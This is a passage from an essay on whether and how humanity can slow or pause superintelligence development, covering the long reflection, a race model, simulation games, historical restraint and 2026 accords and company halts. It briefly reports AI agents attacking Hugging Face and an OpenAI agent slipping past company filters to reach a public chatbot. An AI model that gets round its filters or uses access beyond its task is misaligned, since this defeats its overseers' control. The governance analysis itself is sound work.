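The most ambitious proposal for keeping choices open is the "long reflection", which Ord describes in *The Precipice* and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps many centuries, to work out what kind of future it wanted. Meanwhile, it would avoid irreversible steps such as dividing up the galaxy.

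A long period of reflection is attractive because it keeps options open. If civilization can last a billion years, ten thousand years of reflection would take only 0.001% of that time, and people might discover that their present values are as mistaken as the 17th century's acceptance of slavery. People who want superintelligence to extend their own lives would lose much more from the delay.

The main objection is that someone has to stop everyone who doesn't want to wait. If the first groups to reach other stars can keep them, each group has a strong reason to leave early. An authority able to prevent this would need power over the whole world, and it could use that power to stay in place, causing the lock-in that waiting was meant to avoid. The economist Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post, worried that people might never end such a regime.

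People also might not learn what they needed to. A thousand years of debate might bring moral views closer together, but it might equally leave people more attached to the views they started with. Some people, if they could modify their own minds, might make themselves so certain of their religion or political party that no argument could change their views.

The long reflection would also come too late for the decisions people face first, because it can't begin until humanity gets through the hurried period that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

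A more modest approach is to give new arrangements an expiry date. The US Constitution has included rules with and without one. One clause prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another prevented anyone from amending that clause before then. Congress banned the trade as soon as it was allowed to. The rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent has no expiry date, and it is still in force although the largest state now has more than 60 times as many people as the smallest.

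Expiry dates work only if the people in power respect them or can be made to. MacAskill suggests that two countries might use AGI to enforce a treaty, after checking that all their military and police AIs were aligned with the treaty. He adds that the treaty wouldn't have to be permanent. Such AI could enforce an expiry date as firmly as any other term, even against a government that wanted to stay in power. But governments could rely on it only after solving alignment, so it can't keep their choices open before then.

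## Can anyone choose, and who is choosing now?

Waiting is possible only if someone can hold back. Kaplan says humanity must choose, but he also thinks that one company stopping alone would help nobody, and many developers believe competition already leaves them no choice. If they are right, it hardly matters which decisions people could undo, because nobody can decide differently.

### A race that nobody wants

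*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how careful people can end up taking terrible risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

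A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is better than letting a rival win by *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, at

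*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or they take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each settles on a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5, so both prefer an agreement to do that over racing. But each can gain by secretly breaking it. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, while the other team's payoff falls to about 0.41.

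With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility predictably make things worse, and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the runner-up, and its safety level equals the gap between them divided by *e*. If the gap is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions. The leading AI companies publish their benchmark scores and are rarely more than a few months apart, which is close to the worst case in this model.

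The model leaves out a lot, since its teams can't talk, sign contracts or inspect each other, and they choose their safety level only once. Countries that want a treaty have to know what their rivals can do, or they can't check compliance. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy hinders trust. They would rather have teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and would steer research towards methods where skimping on safety gains little. Doubling µ to 2 has that effect, and the two hostile teams in the worked case then take full precautions without any agreement, as long as nobody knows anyone's capability.

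So each team in the race can still choose freely, but none can choose the outcome they all want unless something holds the others to it.

### What players did in 43 games

People might behave better than the model predicts. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on those sessions.

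Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team invents up to two policy actions and divides its researchers among projects on a fixed tree of technologies. Teams commit to their choices before they see what the others are doing, and they can keep actions secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The technology at the top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

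In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Many of the players knew the dangers well, and in at least ten games most players worked in AI development or governance. The company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but left most of the safety research until the end or tried to get someone else to pay for it.

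Teams in the games rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Governments mostly reacted to earlier problems, and some players were still working on misinformation when companies were about to automate a large share of all jobs.

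These results shouldn't be read as probabilities, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they gave the teams victory conditions. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Players also know that nobody will die if a dice roll goes badly. Still, it is surprising that no team of worried experts took the offer to wait, and the facilitators became much more concerned about a race leading to war. The games went best when governments recognised the stakes early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification, but even then the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

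In a May 2026 research agenda, Anthropic (2026) asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how the leaders of AI companies, their boards and governments make decisions. The company also asked at what points anyone could slow such an explosion, whether governments or companies should have that power, and whether companies might need crisis hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow. Clark told Axios that rival nations found ways during the Cold War to talk about a technology that threatened everyone's existence, and will have to do so again.

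A drill with real executives and officials could find problems that a game between volunteers can't. It might show that nobody knows who may order a halt, or that a board needs three days to meet when it has only three hours. In *AI 2027*, the White House sets up its committee only after the newspapers have the story. But a drill wouldn't change what people want. Everyone wants to leave a burning building, but a company may not want to be the first to halt AI development because it could lose to its competitors.

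### Bombs, genes and clones

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards. It would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up its veto. In July, while the talks went on, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in Operation Crossroads. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without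 Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Two governments made the decision, and they failed to agree mainly over who should go first. The United States wanted to keep its lead until inspections had been shown to work, and the Soviet Union saw this as a way to make that lead permanent. A treaty on superintelligence would raise almost the same problem. But China is much closer behind in AI than the Soviet Union seemed to be in 1946, so it has less to fear from a freeze. Plan A is also meant to avoid the dispute by having both countries pause together and giving China access to American research. AI is harder in another way, because private companies own the leading projects and depend on them for income.

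Biologists did better in 1974. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded, and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

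The scientists could decide for themselves because there were few of them, they depended on the same public funders, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. By pausing for several months, they gave up little except the chance to be first. Amodei's version of pacing is similar in that he also wants researchers to stop briefly, improve their precautions and carry on. But an AI company could gain far more by cheating than a biologist could in 1974, potentially a market worth trillions rather than, at most, a publication.

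The restraint on human reproductive cloning is the most lasting success of the three. After Scottish scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people. They never agreed on a binding world treaty because they disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 the UN settled for a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that they cloned a human being.

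National parliaments, funding agencies and doctors all took part in the decision not to clone people, and it has held mostly because there is so little to gain from breaking it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the same with people would cause many failed pregnancies and probably sick children. A country without clones doesn't fall behind in anything. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, defied a similar consensus by editing the genes of embryos that became babies, and he needed only a small team. Other countries condemned him instead of trying to catch up. They would be very unlikely to react that way to the first superintelligence.

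### Technologies that people gave up

Restraint may work more often than famous cases suggest. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons countries built and forget the ones they decided against. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, with 670,000 times the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

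Maas has collected about 160 possible cases but says that many need much more study. It is often hard to tell why people stopped. Some feared the risks or wanted to keep a treaty. Others ran out of money, lost a bureaucratic fight or concluded that the technology wouldn't work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive, and missiles could do much of their job. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it just as well. Cases where few people wanted the technology are weak evidence about whether people can refuse one they badly want.

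Maas concludes that restraint is easier when development takes a long time with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controls the work, and when the public dislikes it. In 2022 he thought AI mostly lacked these features. The long wait for profitable products is now even more clearly missing, because companies can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence and use the money to build the next. He also points out that much past restraint came from budgets, courts and office politics, without any treaty. A slowdown might therefore start with investors who fear lawsuits, before any president acts.

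### Who stopped OpenAI?

In 2026 one of the leading companies did stop some of its work, twice.

The first halt came after AI agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be critically good at hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems better and extend its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

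On 20 September, an OpenAI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company resumed on 1 October and no longer allows internet access during frontier training.

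No government ordered either halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said in August that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Executives make the larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

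The same leaders can change the rules. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company reserved the right to do so if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model similarly take one another into account when choosing their precautions.

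Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the halt. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that would require a halt, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and doubted that voluntary safeguards would work without government oversight.

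Neff's doubt is reasonable, but OpenAI lost money and time in a very close race by halting, so competition doesn't make every pause impossible. However, the halts lasted days or weeks and followed accidents that had embarrassed the company and exposed it to lawsuits. They show that a company will stop to deal with the damage from an accident, but nobody has yet seen one stop for long enough to lose its place in the race.

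### What is binding?

Very little of what leaders signed or proposed in the autumn of 2026 obliges anyone to stop anything.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check again, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing several of these things.

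Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding. The auditor can report a danger but can't halt a project, so that power stays with each company's executives and directors. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better audits would have helped only if those executives had acted on them. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

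Some laws already apply to AI developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework showing how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it can't forbid a training run. The European Commission can fine a developer or keep a dangerous model off the European market, but an American company could continue training the model at home. Forkast reported that a bill called the Kill Switch Act was before Congress in August, but no federal law yet makes an official responsible for deciding whether a training run may go ahead.

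Antitrust law is fully binding, and it discourages companies from slowing down together because it forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the subscribers won, a court could stop the companies from slowing down together, but it couldn't stop any of them from building superintelligence. Each company could still slow down alone, but under the race model that would put it at a disadvantage. Limits set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

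Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, could probably stop more AI projects than anyone else, since nearly all the leading developers work in their countries. They discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what these were, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. That channel could become the hotline Anthropic asked about. Neither government has promised to halt anything or to let the other check whether it has.

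Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Most of the countries that signed have no frontier AI project on their territory that they could stop.

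Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to a November statement from the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes the United States and China, which is a big advantage over the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions, so each government would have to turn the compact into law itself.

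OpenAI has started to ask for firmer rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a newer proposal, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI reached an agreed threshold. To help establish a common measure of progress, the company has also published how its models' ability to predict text has changed over time. In the race model, this kind of information makes a race more dangerous, but an agreement on thresholds couldn't work without it. OpenAI hasn't said what the first threshold should be.

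### Who has the right to decide?

For now a few executives are choosing, while watching one another, and the presidents of the United States and China could overrule them but haven't. The public doesn't seem to want this. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence delayed, and in a 2025 Gallup survey 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. The median figures were 55% for their own country and 53% for the European Union, but only 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two governments that could do most.

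These polls are better at showing what people distrust than what they would choose. Gallup's question at least included a tradeoff. People would find it harder to support a slowdown that also delayed a cure for their own illness, and few surveys include a question like that.

The argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they see the evidence first and can act on it within minutes. A government would have taken much longer than OpenAI to stop the run in September. But the companies would also gain the most from continuing. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can decline to buy the shares, but the rest of humanity would face the same risk without being asked.

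Unlike companies, governments can make every competitor within their borders stop at the same time. In democracies, voters can also remove them from office. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for urgent government action alongside collective action by the laboratories. But governments answer only to their own citizens. About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024, and his decision about superintelligence could affect eight billion. Governments also change their minds. In Intelligence Rising, agreements that had taken several turns to build often collapsed when an American election brought the other party to power.

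An international body could represent everyone who bears the risk, but it would run into Baruch's problem. If the great powers have a veto, each can protect its own project, and if they don't, they may refuse to join. It is also unclear how the body should count votes. With one vote per country, the 10,000 people of Tuvalu would have as much say as the 1.4 billion of India. The body might also be very hard to remove later, like the guardian of a long reflection.

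Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Nobody knows how to hold such a vote, but ordinary citizens have made a smaller decision of this kind. In 1976, a year after Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to study it. After listening to scientists on both sides for several months, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with precautions slightly stricter than the national ones, and the council agreed.

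The Cambridge board's work suggests that people without special training can judge a technical risk sensibly. But its members had months, and the experts could tell them nearly everything they knew. Citizens judging an AI company today couldn't see much of the best evidence, because it is secret, and in an emergency they might have only hours. It would make more sense for citizens, or the legislators they elect, to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what should trigger a halt, and to let officials act when the time comes. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will escape, but they have no special authority to decide what chance everyone else should accept.

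When several bodies have a say, the result depends heavily on how they combine their judgements. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 80% chance of approving a project. If any one of them can let it go ahead, it almost certainly will. If at least three must agree, the chance is 94%, and if all five must agree, it falls to 33%. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure a fatal illness would hate requiring unanimity, while someone who expects it to kill everyone would think even that rule too lax.
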